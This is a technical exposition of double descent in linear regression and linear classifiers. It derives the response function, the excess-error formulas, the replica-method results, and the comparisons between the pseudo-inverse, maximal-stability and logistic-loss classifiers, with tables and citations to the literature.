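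The 1990 paper had already found a divergence at α = 1, caused by noise added to the weights throughout training rather than noise in the labels. For α > 1, weight noise of strength T increases the error by T times the average of 1/a, or T/(α − 1), which is the label-noise formula with T in place of σ². For α < 1, nothing pulls the weights back along the directions with eigenvalue zero. Label noise does not affect the weights along these directions, but weight noise makes them wander further and further from their starting point, so the error grows for as long as training lasts.

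### Adding one example at a time

Weight decay makes the calculation easier, even for a reader who only cares about the case without it. Suppose the fit minimises the mean squared training error plus λ‖w‖². The weights are then

w = (A + μI)⁻¹Xᵀy/p, with μ = λ/γ.

The response function G is the average of 1/(a_i + μ) over all p eigenvalues, or equivalently the trace of (A + μI)⁻¹ divided by p. The name comes from physics, since G is the average distance a weight moves per unit of a small force applied to it during the fit. When G is large, the data and the weight decay constrain the weights only weakly.

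Hertz, Krogh and Thorbergsson found G by summing a series of diagrams, and Opper found it by the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered materials. Sollich (1994), in *Learning in large linear perceptrons and why the thermodynamic limit is relevant*, instead derived G with a few lines of matrix algebra, by calculating how it changes when one example is added.

Write M for A + μI. A new input x changes M to M + xxᵀ/p. The inverse of the new matrix is

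(M + xxᵀ/p)⁻¹ = M⁻¹ − (1/p) · M⁻¹xxᵀM⁻¹ / (1 + xᵀM⁻¹x/p),

which one can check by multiplying both sides by M + xxᵀ/p. Taking the trace and dividing by p gives

G(n + 1) = G(n) − (1/p) · z₂/(1 + z₁), where z₁ = xᵀM⁻¹x/p and z₂ = xᵀM⁻²x/p.

Both z₁ and z₂ depend on the new input x. Since x is independent of the earlier examples and its entries are uncorrelated with variance 1, the mean of z₁ is the trace of M⁻¹ divided by p, which is G. The mean of z₂ is the trace of M⁻² divided by p, which is −∂G/∂μ. The fluctuations around these means are of order 1/√p, so they disappear in the limit.

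One more example raises α by 1/p. The change in G divided by 1/p therefore becomes a derivative, and the recursion becomes a differential equation:

∂G/∂α = (∂G/∂μ) / (1 + G).

Before any examples arrive, A is zero and G = 1/μ. To solve the equation, look for paths in the plane of α and μ along which G stays constant. The equation requires μ to fall at the rate 1/(1 + G) as α grows. Since G does not change along a path, neither does the rate, and every path is a straight line. A path that starts at α = 0 with weight decay μ₀ has G = 1/μ₀ throughout, and by the time it reaches α its weight decay has dropped to μ = μ₀ − α/(1 + G). Replacing μ₀ with 1/G gives

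1/G = μ + α/(1 + G).

This is a quadratic equation for G, and its positive solution is

G = [1 − α − μ + √((1 − α − μ)² + 4μ)] / (2μ).

The eigenvalue density follows from this formula. G is an average of 1/(a_i + μ), so it becomes singular when −μ equals an eigenvalue. With μ = −a, the expression under the root equals (a − a₊)(a − a₋), which is negative exactly when a lies between the edges a₋ and a₊. There the root is imaginary, and the density ρ(a) is the size of G's imaginary part divided by π.

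Sollich also used the recursion to show that G hardly varies between training sets. The neglected terms are of order p^(−3/2) per example, so after n = αp examples they add up to at most order 1/√p. In the limit, every training set has the same G, a property physicists call self-averaging. The formula therefore describes a learner's particular training set, not just an average over many.

### From the response function to the error

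With weight decay, the fit along direction i gives the weight (a_iβ_i + noise)/(a_i + μ), where the noise has variance σ²a_i/p. The mean squared error in this direction is therefore

(μ²β_i² + σ²a_i/p) / (a_i + μ)².

If one replaces β_i² with its average ‖β‖²/p and sums over the directions, everything reduces to G and its derivative:

excess error = σ²G + μ(σ² − μ‖β‖²) · ∂G/∂μ.

Sollich credits this formula to Krogh and Hertz (1992). His version has an extra factor of ½ because he halves the squared error. The second term is zero when μ = σ²/‖β‖². Krogh and Hertz measured noise relative to the teacher and showed that a weight decay equal to the noise variance improves generalisation and suppresses overfitting.

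To return to the minimum-norm solution, let μ shrink to zero. For α > 1 the equation for G becomes 1/G = α/(1 + G), so G = 1/(α − 1), and the second term of the error vanishes. For α < 1 the zero eigenvalues make G grow without limit:

G ≈ (1 − α)/μ + α/(1 − α).

The first part of G contributes σ²(1 − α)/μ to the term σ²G, but the derivative term contains the same quantity with a minus sign and cancels it. The derivative term also contributes (1 − α)‖β‖², which is the lost signal. In terms of γ = 1/α, the result is

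- σ²γ/(1 − γ) for γ < 1
- (1 − 1/γ)‖β‖² + σ²/(γ − 1) for γ > 1

At γ = 1 and small μ, G is about 1/√μ and the error is about σ²/(2√μ). The error diverges as μ goes to zero, but any fixed positive weight decay keeps it finite.

The Gaussian theorem for finite n and p gives the same expressions if one drops the 1 from the denominators n − p − 1 and p − n − 1 in its noise terms. Sollich makes the same comparison for G and finds that, without weight decay, the exact average is 1/(α − 1 − 1/p) when α exceeds 1 + 1/p, so the limit omits a correction of order 1/p.

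Hastie and colleagues later proved the two-part formula for a broad class of features. The features must be independent, with mean zero and variance 1. If they all follow one distribution, it must have a finite moment of some order above four. Features that are +1 or −1 with equal probability meet these conditions. The long-tailed features in Rosset and Tibshirani's simulation fall just outside the theorem because their fourth moment is infinite. As with Sollich's G, the error converges with probability one for a single sequence of training sets.

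### The shape of the curve

The limiting error depends on n and p only through their ratio, which is why, as Loog and colleagues note, the physics papers often plotted error against α. Hastie and colleagues plot it against γ, so models with more parameters than examples are on the right. The table shows the limiting error for σ² = 1. Ignoring the data gives an error of ‖β‖², which is 1 in the second column and 5 in the third. The last column shows the squared length of the fitted weights, computed from Hastie and colleagues' formula.

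| γ = p/n | Excess error, SNR = 1 | Excess error, SNR = 5 | ‖w‖², SNR = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6.00 |
| 0.8 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 9.00 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| 1.25 | 4.20 | 5.00 | 8.00 |
| 1.5 | 2.33 | 3.67 | 5.33 |
| 1.81 | 1.68 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 3.83 | 2.17 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 4.61 | 0.61 |

Below the threshold, the error does not depend on the signal strength and rises from zero to infinity as γ increases. Above the threshold, the error from lost signal increases with γ at the rate ‖β‖²/γ², while the noise term decreases at the rate σ²/(γ − 1)². If the signal-to-noise ratio is 1 or less, the noise term always changes faster. The total error then decreases steadily toward ‖β‖² from above, so no model above the threshold has a lower error than one that ignores the data.

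If the ratio is greater than 1, the two rates are equal at

γ = √SNR / (√SNR − 1),

and the error has a local minimum there. For a ratio of 5 this is γ ≈ 1.81. It is the same point as the one on the learning curve, n = p(1 − σ/‖β‖), at which more data start to hurt. Substituting it into the formula gives an excess error of 2σ‖β‖ − σ², which is lower than the error of ignoring the data by exactly (‖β‖ − σ)². With a ratio of 5 that is an improvement from 5 to 3.47, or about 31%. Beyond the minimum the error climbs back towards ‖β‖².

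Around the peak, the fitted model is worse than no model. Hastie and colleagues give the boundaries of this region as γ = SNR/(SNR + 1) and γ = SNR/(SNR − 1), which in terms of α are 1 + 1/SNR and 1 − 1/SNR. For a signal-to-noise ratio of 5, the region runs from 0.8 to 1.2 examples per parameter, and for a ratio of 100 it runs from 0.99 to 1.01. Cleaner labels therefore make the peak narrower, but its height remains infinite unless the noise is exactly zero, in which case the peak disappears.

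The lowest error always occurs with fewer parameters than examples, because σ²γ/(1 − γ) goes to zero with γ. Below the threshold, the error matches that of the best model beyond the peak once γ falls to 1 − 1/(2√SNR), or 0.78 when the SNR is 5. The formula assumes that the model contains every relevant feature at every γ, so this result is not a reason to prefer small models.

Belkin and colleagues attributed the second descent to larger models being able to fit the data exactly with a shorter weight vector. In the last column of the table, this length peaks with the error and at first falls with it, but it keeps falling toward zero while the error starts to rise again at γ = 1.81. Shrinking the weights reduces the error from noise, but past a certain point it increases the error from lost signal by more.

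## The replica method for the same problem

The eigenvalue calculation starts from a formula for the fitted weights, w = (A + μI)⁻¹Xᵀy/p, which exists only because the training error is quadratic in the weights. Most training rules have no such formula, but the replica method, which Opper used to find G, does not need one. The method involves steps that nobody has fully justified, so linear regression with weight decay is a good place to learn it, because the eigenvalue calculation gives the right answer for comparison.

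### Training error as an energy

Define the energy of a weight vector w as

E(w) = ½ · (sum over examples of (y − x·w)²) + ½pμ‖w‖².

The weights with the lowest energy are the fitted weights above. Physicists consider all the other weight vectors too, and give each a probability proportional to e^(−E(w)/T), where T is a temperature. At a very high temperature the energy hardly matters and every weight vector is about equally likely. As T falls to zero, only the weights with the lowest energy keep any probability, as Biehl (2021) explains in *The Statistical Physics of Learning Revisited*. To make the probabilities add up to 1, one divides by the partition function

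Z = ∫ e^(−E(w)/T) dw.

At low temperature the lowest energy dominates this integral, so −T log Z approaches the minimum that training reaches.

Z depends on the training set, and we average log Z over training sets because the mean of Z can be far from its typical value. *Replica Method for the Machine Learning Theorist* (Bordelon, Shan and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with coin tosses. Suppose Y is 2 raised to the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin. A typical value of Y is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, but the mean is 1.5¹⁰⁰, about 360 times larger, because rare runs with many heads dominate it. The mean of log Y is 50 log 2, the log of the typical value. Similarly, rare training sets that happen to be easy to fit dominate the mean of Z.

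### Averaging over copies

The mean of log Z is hard to calculate directly, but the mean of a whole-number power of Z is not. The replica method connects the two through the identity

mean of log Z = limit, as s goes to 0, of (1/s) · log(mean of Zˢ).

In the coin-toss example, the mean of Yˢ is ((1 + 2ˢ)/2)¹⁰⁰, so each toss contributes a factor of 3/2 for s = 1, 5/2 for s = 2 and 9/2 for s = 3. The formula also works for fractional s, and as s shrinks to 0 the right-hand side approaches 50 log 2, which is the mean of log Y.

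For whole s, Zˢ is an integral over s weight vectors that all face the same training set. These are the copies, or replicas. Consider one random example and fixed weights. Copy a makes the error

e_a = x·(β − w_a) + ε.

If the features and the noise are Gaussian, the errors of the s copies are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, and only their covariances matter:

mean of e_a e_b = σ² + (β − w_a)·(β − w_b).

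The average over training sets therefore depends on the weights only through the overlaps w_a·β and w_a·w_b, which are the order parameters. The copies are independent for any given training set, but averaging over the data they share couples them. *Four lectures on Statistical Physics of Learning* (Loureiro, 2024) describes this as the general pattern in replica calculations.

Let C be the s × s matrix of these covariances. By a Gaussian integral, each example contributes a factor det(I + C/T)^(−1/2), so n independent examples contribute its nth power. The next step is to find the volume of weight vectors that have given overlaps. For a single copy with w·β = m and ‖w‖² = r, the part of w perpendicular to β has squared length r − m²/‖β‖² and lies in a space of p − 1 dimensions. The volume of such vectors grows like (r − m²/‖β‖²)^(p/2). For s copies, the quantity in brackets becomes the determinant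 of the matrix with entries w_a·w_b − (w_a·β)(w_b·β)/‖β‖².

Every factor is now the exponential of p times a function of a few overlaps. When p is large, the overlaps at which the total exponent is stationary determine the integral, so a problem with p unknown weights becomes one with a few unknown numbers.

### Equivalent copies and zero temperature

To take s to zero, one has to guess how the overlaps depend on the copies. The simplest guess, replica symmetry, is that all copies are equivalent:

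- each copy has the same overlap with the teacher, w_a·β = m
- each copy has the same squared length, ‖w_a‖² = r
- each pair of copies has the same overlap, w_a·w_b = q

Both determinants then belong to matrices with a + b on the diagonal and b everywhere else. Such a determinant is aˢ⁻¹(a + sb), and its logarithm divided by s tends to log a + b/a as s goes to 0. Substituting gives the mean of log Z, divided by p/2 and up to a constant:

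log(r − q) + (q − m²/‖β‖²)/(r − q) − μr/T − α · [log(1 + (r − q)/T) + (V/T)/(1 + (r − q)/T)],

where V = σ² + ‖β‖² − 2m + q.

The difference r − q is half the mean squared distance between two copies. As the temperature falls, the copies converge on the same minimum and this distance shrinks in proportion to T, so write r − q = Tχ. Multiplying the expression by −T and letting T go to zero removes the logarithms and leaves

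F(m, q, χ) = μq + αV/(1 + χ) − (q − m²/‖β‖²)/χ.

Now r and q are equal, so V is the test error of the fitted weights, and F is the minimum training energy divided by p/2. Setting the derivative of F with respect to q to zero gives

1/χ = μ + α/(1 + χ).

Sollich's recursion gave the same equation for the response function, so χ = G. The two agree because, at temperature T, the copies have a Gaussian distribution around the fitted weights with total variance exactly TG, so r − q = TG.

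Physicists usually write the equation as

α/(1 + G) = 1/G − λ_phys.

Bordelon and colleagues, for example, give the inputs a variance of 1/p and minimise the sum of the squared errors plus λ_phys times the squared length of the weights. In the convention used so far, the inputs have variance 1 and λ multiplies ‖w‖² next to the mean squared error. The sum is n times the mean, which multiplies the weight decay by n, and the rescaled inputs divide it by p. Hence

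λ_phys = μ = αλ = λ/γ.

λ and λ_phys are equal only at the threshold. With four examples per parameter, λ = 0.1 corresponds to λ_phys = 0.4. A learning curve at fixed λ therefore differs from one at fixed λ_phys.

The other two derivatives of F give the overlap with the teacher and the test error:

- m = (1 − μG)‖β‖²
- V = (σ² + μ²G²‖β‖²) / (1 − αG²/(1 + G)²)

When μ goes to zero with α < 1, μG approaches 1 − α, so m approaches α‖β‖². Subtracting σ² from V gives the same excess error as the eigenvalue formula. *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2020) derives the formula as a special case of a replica calculation for a much wider class of models, and its simulations with 800 Gaussian features agree with the formula. *A renormalization-group inspired lattice-based framework for piecewise generalized linear models*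 (2026) also uses replicas to recover Krogh and Hertz's 1992 result.

The order parameters contain more information than the error. The table is for 0.8 examples per parameter, ‖β‖² = 5 and σ² = 1.

| μ | λ | G | Overlap with teacher, m | Squared length, q | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | infinite | 4.00 | 8.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 2.24 | 2.76 | 2.76 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.68 | 1.61 | 1.02 | 2.79 |

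Without weight decay, the student is longer than the teacher, and the part of it perpendicular to the teacher accounts for 4.8 of its squared length of 8. Weight decay reduces the overlap but removes more of the perpendicular part. The middle row uses the best weight decay, μ = σ²/‖β‖², and has m = q. With this μ and a temperature of σ², e^(−E/T)/Z is the posterior distribution of the teacher, given the data and a normal prior with the right variance. The teacher is then statistically equivalent to another copy of the student, so a student's overlap with it equals its overlap with another student. Loureiro derives this equality from the Nishimori identity. In linear regression neither overlap depends on the temperature, so the equality also holds at T = 0.

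F also shows what kind of transition occurs at α = 1. Since its other derivatives vanish, F changes with α at the rate V/(1 + G). Without weight decay, this rate is 0 for α < 1 and σ² for α > 1. Until the number of examples reaches the number of parameters, the model can fit each new example without increasing the sum of squared training errors. After that, each new example adds σ² to the sum on average. Bordelon and colleagues call this jump in the slope a first-order phase transition, and any positive weight decay smooths it out.

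### Training rules without a closed-form solution

Nothing in the method requires a formula for w. The squared error enters F only through the term αV/(1 + G), which has a simple interpretation. Take one example with label y, and let ω be the prediction of a student trained on all the other examples. Once the example joins the training set, the prediction moves to the value z that minimises

(z − ω)²/(2G) + loss(y, z).

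The first term is the penalty for disturbing the fit to the other examples. It is small when G is large, because the weights are then only weakly constrained. For a loss of ½(y − z)², the minimum is ½(y − ω)²/(1 + G). Averaging this over examples gives ½V/(1 + G).

For another loss, such as the logistic loss used in classification, one puts it into the minimisation and solves the resulting equations numerically. Loureiro's general version has six unknowns: two overlaps, a response, and an auxiliary variable for each of these three. *Replica analysis of overfitting in generalized linear models* (2020) applies the method to a family of models that includes logistic regression. In that paper, the number of parameters is proportional to the number of examples, and the true weights affect the outcome only through their length.

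Elizabeth Gardner had shown in 1988 how far one can get without specifying a training algorithm at all. The question was how many random patterns a single neuron can store, as Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023) recount in *Neural networks*. The neuron outputs the sign of x·w, and it has stored a pattern x with label y = ±1 if y(x·w) is positive. Gardner considered all weight vectors of a fixed length and calculated the volume of those that store every pattern:

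Z = ∫ dw · (1 if y(x·w) > 0 for every example, 0 otherwise).

Each pattern removes part of this volume, so the typical volume shrinks as α, the number of patterns per weight, grows. The mean of log Z measures the typical volume, and the replica method calculates it using copies of the system. The parameter q is the overlap between two weight vectors picked at random from those that store all the patterns. As the volume shrinks to zero, the two vectors must become identical, and q rises to their squared length. For random labels, this happens at α = 2.

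Gardner's calculation uses random labels, so there is no rule to learn, and therefore no teacher and no m. *Statistical Theory of Learning a Rule* (1989) replaced the random labels with noisy examples from a teacher perceptron, and used replicas to study how well a student perceptron learns the rule.

### What the method assumes, and what has been proved

According to Loureiro, most steps in a replica calculation can be justified with extra work, but two cannot. The first extends a formula from whole numbers of copies s to fractional ones. A function's values at whole numbers do not generally determine it elsewhere. For instance, adding sin(πs) leaves those values unchanged but changes the slope at s = 0 by π. The second swaps the order of two limits. The mean of log Z requires s to go to zero while p is fixed, but the calculation lets p go to infinity first.

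In regression with weight decay, the second problem is the serious one. Weight decay keeps Z below its value with no data, and the whole-number moments of a bounded quantity determine its distribution, so at fixed p the moments permit only one answer. But the calculation continues the large-p approximation to the moments, which is not guaranteed to determine a unique answer.

Replica symmetry is a separate assumption. *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks in-Context* (2025) motivates it by noting that it reduces the overlaps between all pairs of copies to a few numbers and gives the formulas a structure that one can continue to s = 0. If the training problem is convex, the energy has no separate valleys, and low-temperature copies gather around one minimum. Their deviations from it are independent random vectors in a high-dimensional space, so they are nearly perpendicular and every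 pair of copies has the same overlap. If the energy has many valleys, two copies may land in the same one or in different ones, and a single q may not describe every pair. Physicists then use a more elaborate scheme called replica symmetry breaking.

For convex problems, mathematicians have confirmed the replica formulas by other routes. With squared error and weight decay, the theory of random matrices is enough, as in Hastie and colleagues' proof. Vilucchio, Dandi and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotics of Non-Convex Generalized Linear Models in High-Dimensions*, describe two tools for other losses:

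- The Gaussian min-max theorem, which Gordon proved in 1988, compares the training problem, which contains a large random matrix, with a simpler one that contains only random vectors. The simpler problem gives a lower bound on the minimum, and for convex problems a later version of the theorem makes the bound exact.
- Approximate message passing is an algorithm that updates the weights repeatedly, with a correction for having used the same data in earlier steps. Because of this correction, a few deterministic equations track its overlaps from step to step, and the fixed points of these equations are the replica solutions.

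*Generalisation error in learning with random features and the hidden manifold model* (2020) derived a replica formula for fits to randomly generated features. The formula matched rigorous results in the simplest case, but a general proof was still open. The next year, Loureiro and colleagues proved a formula for convex training on a broad class of Gaussian inputs.

Vilucchio and colleagues extended the analysis to non-convex problems by combining the two tools. The min-max theorem bounds the minimum from below, and a message-passing algorithm reaches the bound. Their proof requires the replicon condition, a stability condition that physicists had already proposed. If the condition fails, the replica-symmetric formulas are wrong.

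For linear regression with weight decay, the product is αG²/(1 + G)², which also appears in the denominator of V. The equation for G gives αG/(1 + G) = 1 − μG, so the product is below 1 for every positive μ. It approaches 1 only at α = 1 as the weight decay goes to zero, where the test error diverges.

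## Perceptrons with yes-or-no outputs

The students in the previous sections predict real numbers, but the first published peak came from classifiers, whose outputs are yes or no. Loog and colleagues trace it to Vallet, Cailton and Refregier, three researchers at the French company Thomson-CSF, who trained classifiers on artificial data with the pseudo-inverse solution and found double descent as the number of examples varied. Their 1989 paper, *Solving the problem of overfitting of the pseudo-inverse solution for classification learning*, attributed the poor performance to the spread of the eigenvalues of the inputs' covariance matrix and proposed two remedies, one linear and one with a second layer. The next year, Opper, Kinzel, Kleinz and Nehl proved that, for large systems of a particular kind, the pseudo-inverse solution improves as soon as α, the number of examples per parameter, moves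 away from 1.

### Why clean labels still give a peak

The inputs x are isotropic Gaussian, the teacher β has length 1, and h = x·β. The label y = sign(h) is +1 or −1, with no noise. The student fits these labels by minimum-norm least squares, w = X⁺y, and classifies a new input by the sign of x·w. A linear teacher gives no peak without label noise or omitted features, but sign labels do give one because they are not a linear function of the inputs and the student is linear. For example, inputs with h = 0.1 and h = 2 both have the label +1, so the squared error is positive for any student whose outputs on them differ.

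The size of the mismatch comes from splitting the label into a linear part and a remainder:

sign(h) = √(2/π) · h + r.

The yes-or-no label sign(h), where h is a standard normal number, can be written as √(2/π)h + r. The coefficient √(2/π), about 0.80, is the mean of h · sign(h) = |h|, and it makes r uncorrelated with h. Since sign(h)² is always 1, the linear part has variance 2/π, about 0.64, and r has the remaining 1 − 2/π, about 0.36. For least squares, the yes-or-no teacher is therefore equivalent to a linear teacher with weights √(2/π)β and label noise of variance 0.36, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.75.

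In *Dynamics of Training*, Bos and Opper split the output of any teacher of the form g(h) into a linear part and noise. The linear part has coefficient H, the mean of h · g(h), and the noise has variance G − H², where G is the mean of g(h)². For the sign function, G = 1 and H = √(2/π).

The input completely determines the remainder r, so r is not real noise. But r depends on the input only through h, which involves a single direction, β. It is independent of the input's components in the other p − 1 directions, where it has the same effect as noise. Along β, r is uncorrelated with the input, so its effect on that one weight averages out in the large-size limit.

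The results for linear regression now give the direction of w. For α > 1, the part of w along β has length √(2/π), and the part perpendicular to β has squared length (1 − 2/π)/(α − 1), which is the noise term. For α < 1, the minimum-norm solution recovers only part of the signal:

- the part of w along β has length α√(2/π)
- the total squared length of w is α · 2/π from the signal plus (1 − 2/π) · α/(1 − α) from the noise

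Dividing the length along β by the total length gives the cosine of the angle between student and teacher:

- √(α(1 − α)/(π/2 − α)) for α < 1
- √((α − 1)/(α + π/2 − 2)) for α > 1

The cosine determines the error rate, which is the probability that student and teacher disagree about a new input. Project the input onto the plane that contains β and w. Its direction in that plane is uniformly random, and the two signs differ only if it falls into one of two opposite wedges, each as wide as the angle θ between β and w. Together the wedges cover a fraction 2θ/2π of the circle, so

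error rate = θ/π = arccos(cosine)/π.

With no examples the student guesses, and the error rate is 50%. It falls to about 33% at α ≈ 0.62 and climbs back to 50% at α = 1. After that it only falls, reaching about 21% at α = 2. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) describes the curve between α = 0 and α = 1 as a U, with poor performance at both ends. At α = 1 the perpendicular part of w is infinitely long, so the student's direction contains no information about the teacher's. The error rate can't exceed 50% here, so its peak is finite, while the squared error has an infinite peak.

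The same student's squared error is lowest at α = 1 − σ/‖β‖, which is 0.24 for this signal-to-noise ratio. Between 0.24 and 0.62 examples per parameter, the squared error rises while the error rate continues to fall. In this range, the fitted weights turn towards the teacher but also grow longer, and the extra length makes the outputs less accurate without changing their signs.

*Analytic Study of Double Descent in Binary Classification* (Kini and Thrampoulidis, 2020) extends the calculation to noisy labels and omitted features. In one of its two models, the teacher can now have any length, and the label is +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−h)). As the teacher gets longer, the labels become deterministic, and with no omitted features the formulas reduce to the two cosines above. The error rate at p = n is ½ for any signal strength. The paper's simulations, with 500 examples and 300 repetitions,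 agree with the theory.

### Maximal stability

Opper and colleagues also analysed a different training rule. For weights w that classify every training example correctly, the stability of an example is y(x·w)/‖w‖, its distance from the boundary between the two classes. The perceptron of maximal stability has the weights that make the smallest of these distances as large as possible. Statisticians call the smallest distance the margin. An equivalent definition is easier to compare with the pseudo-inverse solution:

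- maximal stability: the shortest w with y(x·w) ≥ 1 for every example
- pseudo-inverse for α < 1: the shortest w with y(x·w) = 1 for every example

According to Loog and colleagues, the 1990 theory already showed that the error of the maximal-stability perceptron has no peak. Dietrich, Opper and Sompolinsky explain in *Statistical Mechanics of Support Vector Networks* that the support vector machine applies the same rule to nonlinear functions of the inputs.

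When the labels are clean, changing the equality to an inequality removes the peak, because any sufficiently large multiple of β satisfies all the inequalities no matter how many examples there are. There is therefore no number of examples at which an exact fit is barely possible. The inequality allows an input far from the boundary to have an output of 5 or 10. Least squares has to bring that output back to 1, which near α = 1 requires very large weights.

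Dietrich and colleagues note that the maximal-stability weights depend only on the support vectors, the examples for which y(x·w) is exactly 1. Discarding all the other examples leaves the solution unchanged, so it is also the pseudo-inverse solution for the support vectors alone. At α = 1 in the isotropic model, about 62% of the examples are support vectors, so the maximal-stability solution satisfies 0.62 equations per weight, while the pseudo-inverse solution satisfies one. The squared length of the maximal-stability weights is then about 1.6, while that of the pseudo-inverse weights is infinite.

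Those numbers follow from an exact condition in Deng, Kammoun and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *A model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification*, applied to clean labels. Let ρ be the cosine between student and teacher. An example that the student has not seen has the stability

u = ρ|h| + √(1 − ρ²) · z,

where z is a standard normal number independent of h. If u is less than the margin m, training on this example would have to push it up to m. Write (m − u)₊ for the shortfall, which is zero when u exceeds m. The margin after training is the largest m for which some ρ satisfies

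α · (mean of (m − u)₊²) ≤ 1 − ρ²,

and that ρ is the student's cosine. As a check, replace the labels with random ones. Then ρ = 0, u is standard normal, and the mean at m = 0 is ½. The condition can hold only up to α = 2, which is the storage limit that Gardner found for a single neuron.

The table compares the two rules on clean labels. The squared error is the excess over the best linear prediction.

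| α = n/p | Excess squared error, least squares | Error rate, least squares | Error rate, maximal stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0.60 | 38% | 38% |
| 0.62 | 0.83 | 33% | 31% |
| 0.9 | 3.3 | 38% | 28% |
| 1 | infinite | 50% | 27% |
| 1.1 | 3.6 | 37% | 26% |
| 2 | 0.36 | 21% | 19% |
| 10 | 0.04 | 8% | 5% |

With few examples, nearly all of them are support vectors, so the maximal-stability and least-squares solutions almost coincide. Away from the peak, their error rates never differ much in absolute terms, but the ratio between them grows with many examples. The maximal-stability error falls as 0.50/α, a rate that Dietrich and colleagues also derive. The cosine formula for least squares gives about 0.24/√α, because the variance of the remainder r does not depend on the number of examples. At 100 examples per parameter, the error rate is 0.5% for maximal stability and 2.4% for least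 squares.

The inequality also limits the error of students with far more weights than examples. Dietrich and colleagues give a support vector machine all products of pairs of inputs as extra features, so that it has on the order of N² weights for N inputs. They train it on a number of examples proportional to N, using a linear teacher. Its error still falls steadily, as α^(−2/3) rather than α^(−1). The number of support vectors grows only as α^(2/3), so a shrinking fraction of the examples determines the fit, and they describe the overfitting as weak.

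### Real data and added random features

Statisticians and engineers encountered the peak in the error of a classifier called the pseudo-Fisher discriminant. Fisher's linear discriminant separates two classes along the direction in which their means differ most, relative to the spread of the data. It requires the inverse of a covariance matrix, which does not exist when there are more features than examples. The pseudo-Fisher discriminant uses the pseudo-inverse instead, which makes it equivalent to minimum-norm regression on the labels. Loog and colleagues credit Raudys and Duin with the original analysis of its error, in 1998.

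In *Classifiers in almost empty spaces*, Duin (2000) asked how one can build reliable classifiers from very few examples. According to Loog and colleagues, his paper was the first to plot error against the number of features for real data and obtain curves much like those Belkin and colleagues published in 2018. In the same paper, the error of a linear support vector machine had no peak.

The *trunks example* post on 37steps, a pattern-recognition blog, separates two effects that are easy to confuse. Each added feature is less useful than the last, and the error of every classifier eventually rises as the new features become almost pure noise. Only the Fisher discriminant also has a sharp peak in error, at 50 features, where there are as many features as examples. According to Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, the literature traditionally calls the slow rise the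 peaking phenomenon, or the Hughes phenomenon. They plot the pseudo-Fisher error against both the number of examples and the number of features, which gives a surface containing all the learning curves and feature curves. They suggest that Duin was also the first to draw such a surface.

Skurichina and Duin reported in 1998 that adding random features to the pseudo-Fisher discriminant lowers its error at the peak, where the numbers of examples and features are equal. The journal version, *Regularisation of Linear Classifiers by Adding Redundant Features* (Skurichina and Duin, 1999), concludes that the effect is similar to that of other regularisation techniques. The cosine formula gives the size of the gain in the isotropic model. At n = p, the classifier is guessing, with an error rate of 50%. Adding 0.6p features that have the same variance but are unrelated to the label lowers the number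 of examples per parameter to 0.62 and the error rate to 33%.

The formula for the weights shows the similarity to regularisation. If Z is the matrix of added features, the minimum-norm solution involves the inverse of XXᵀ + ZZᵀ instead of XXᵀ. When many features are added, each with a small variance, ZZᵀ is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, which is what weight decay adds. The small eigenvalues of XXᵀ then no longer dominate the inverse.

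Loog and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Krijthe and Loog in which adding unlabelled inputs sometimes regularised the pseudo-Fisher discriminant and sometimes made its error peak worse.

Loog and colleagues sent their letter in 2020 to the journal that had published the paper by Belkin and colleagues. Their main complaint was that the paper presented double descent as historically overlooked, but they acknowledged that it went significantly further by also finding the pattern in two-layer neural networks and random forests. Their most useful point for the theory is that some losses may have no double descent at all, as the results on maximal stability suggest, though those results assume separable classes.

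### The logistic loss and its own threshold

With noisy labels a linear classifier may be unable to get every training example right, and then the maximal-stability weights do not exist. The usual choice is logistic regression, which minimises the sum over examples of

log(1 + e^(−y(x·w))).

This loss gets smaller the further an example lies on the correct side of the boundary, but it never reaches zero. If no w classifies all the examples correctly, gradient descent converges to finite weights. If some w does, the data are separable, and gradient descent can always reduce the loss by making w longer. The length of w then grows without limit, while its direction converges to that of the maximal-stability perceptron. *From Approximation to Emergence* compares this with the selection of the minimum-norm solution in regression. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*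 (2025) gives a version that does not involve training time, in which logistic regression on separable data attains the maximum margin as weight decay goes to zero.

For the logistic loss, the interpolation threshold is therefore the point at which the data become separable. Deng and colleagues calculate it for Gaussian features. When the labels are partly random, the threshold value of γ = p/n lies between 0 and ½, so an exact fit needs fewer than half as many parameters as examples. When the labels are purely random, the threshold is ½, which matches Gardner's limit.

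One of their models has two Gaussian clouds of inputs, one for each class, centred on opposite sides of the origin at distance s from it. If s = 1, the best possible classifier is wrong 16% of the time and the separability threshold is γ ≈ 0.27. If s = 2, the best error rate is about 2% and the threshold is γ ≈ 0.05, or about 20 examples per parameter. For least squares, the threshold is γ = 1 in both cases, because the number of equations that a linear student can solve does not depend on the labels.

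Combining the formulas of Deng and colleagues with those of Kini and Thrampoulidis gives a direct comparison of the losses for s = 1, with no omitted features:

| γ = p/n | Error rate, least squares | Error rate, logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 22% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 28% |
| 1 | 50% | 30% |
| 2 | 34% | 32% |

The logistic error has a kink at the threshold γ = 0.27 but no peak. It climbs quickly from 16% to 27% as γ rises from zero to the threshold, and slowly afterwards. The weights become infinitely long at the threshold, as they do for least squares at γ = 1, but they grow along a direction that separates the two classes and still has a cosine of 0.61 with the teacher. In least squares, the infinite part lies along the one direction in which the inputs barely vary, which is almost unrelated to the teacher.

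Deng and colleagues nevertheless find double descent with the logistic loss, because their larger models include more of the relevant features. They attribute the second descent partly to gradient descent converging to the maximum margin and partly to larger models omitting less of the signal. The table suggests that the omitted signal is essential, since this example has no second descent without it. Their simulations, averaged over 500 runs with 150 parameters, agree with the theory on both sides of the threshold.

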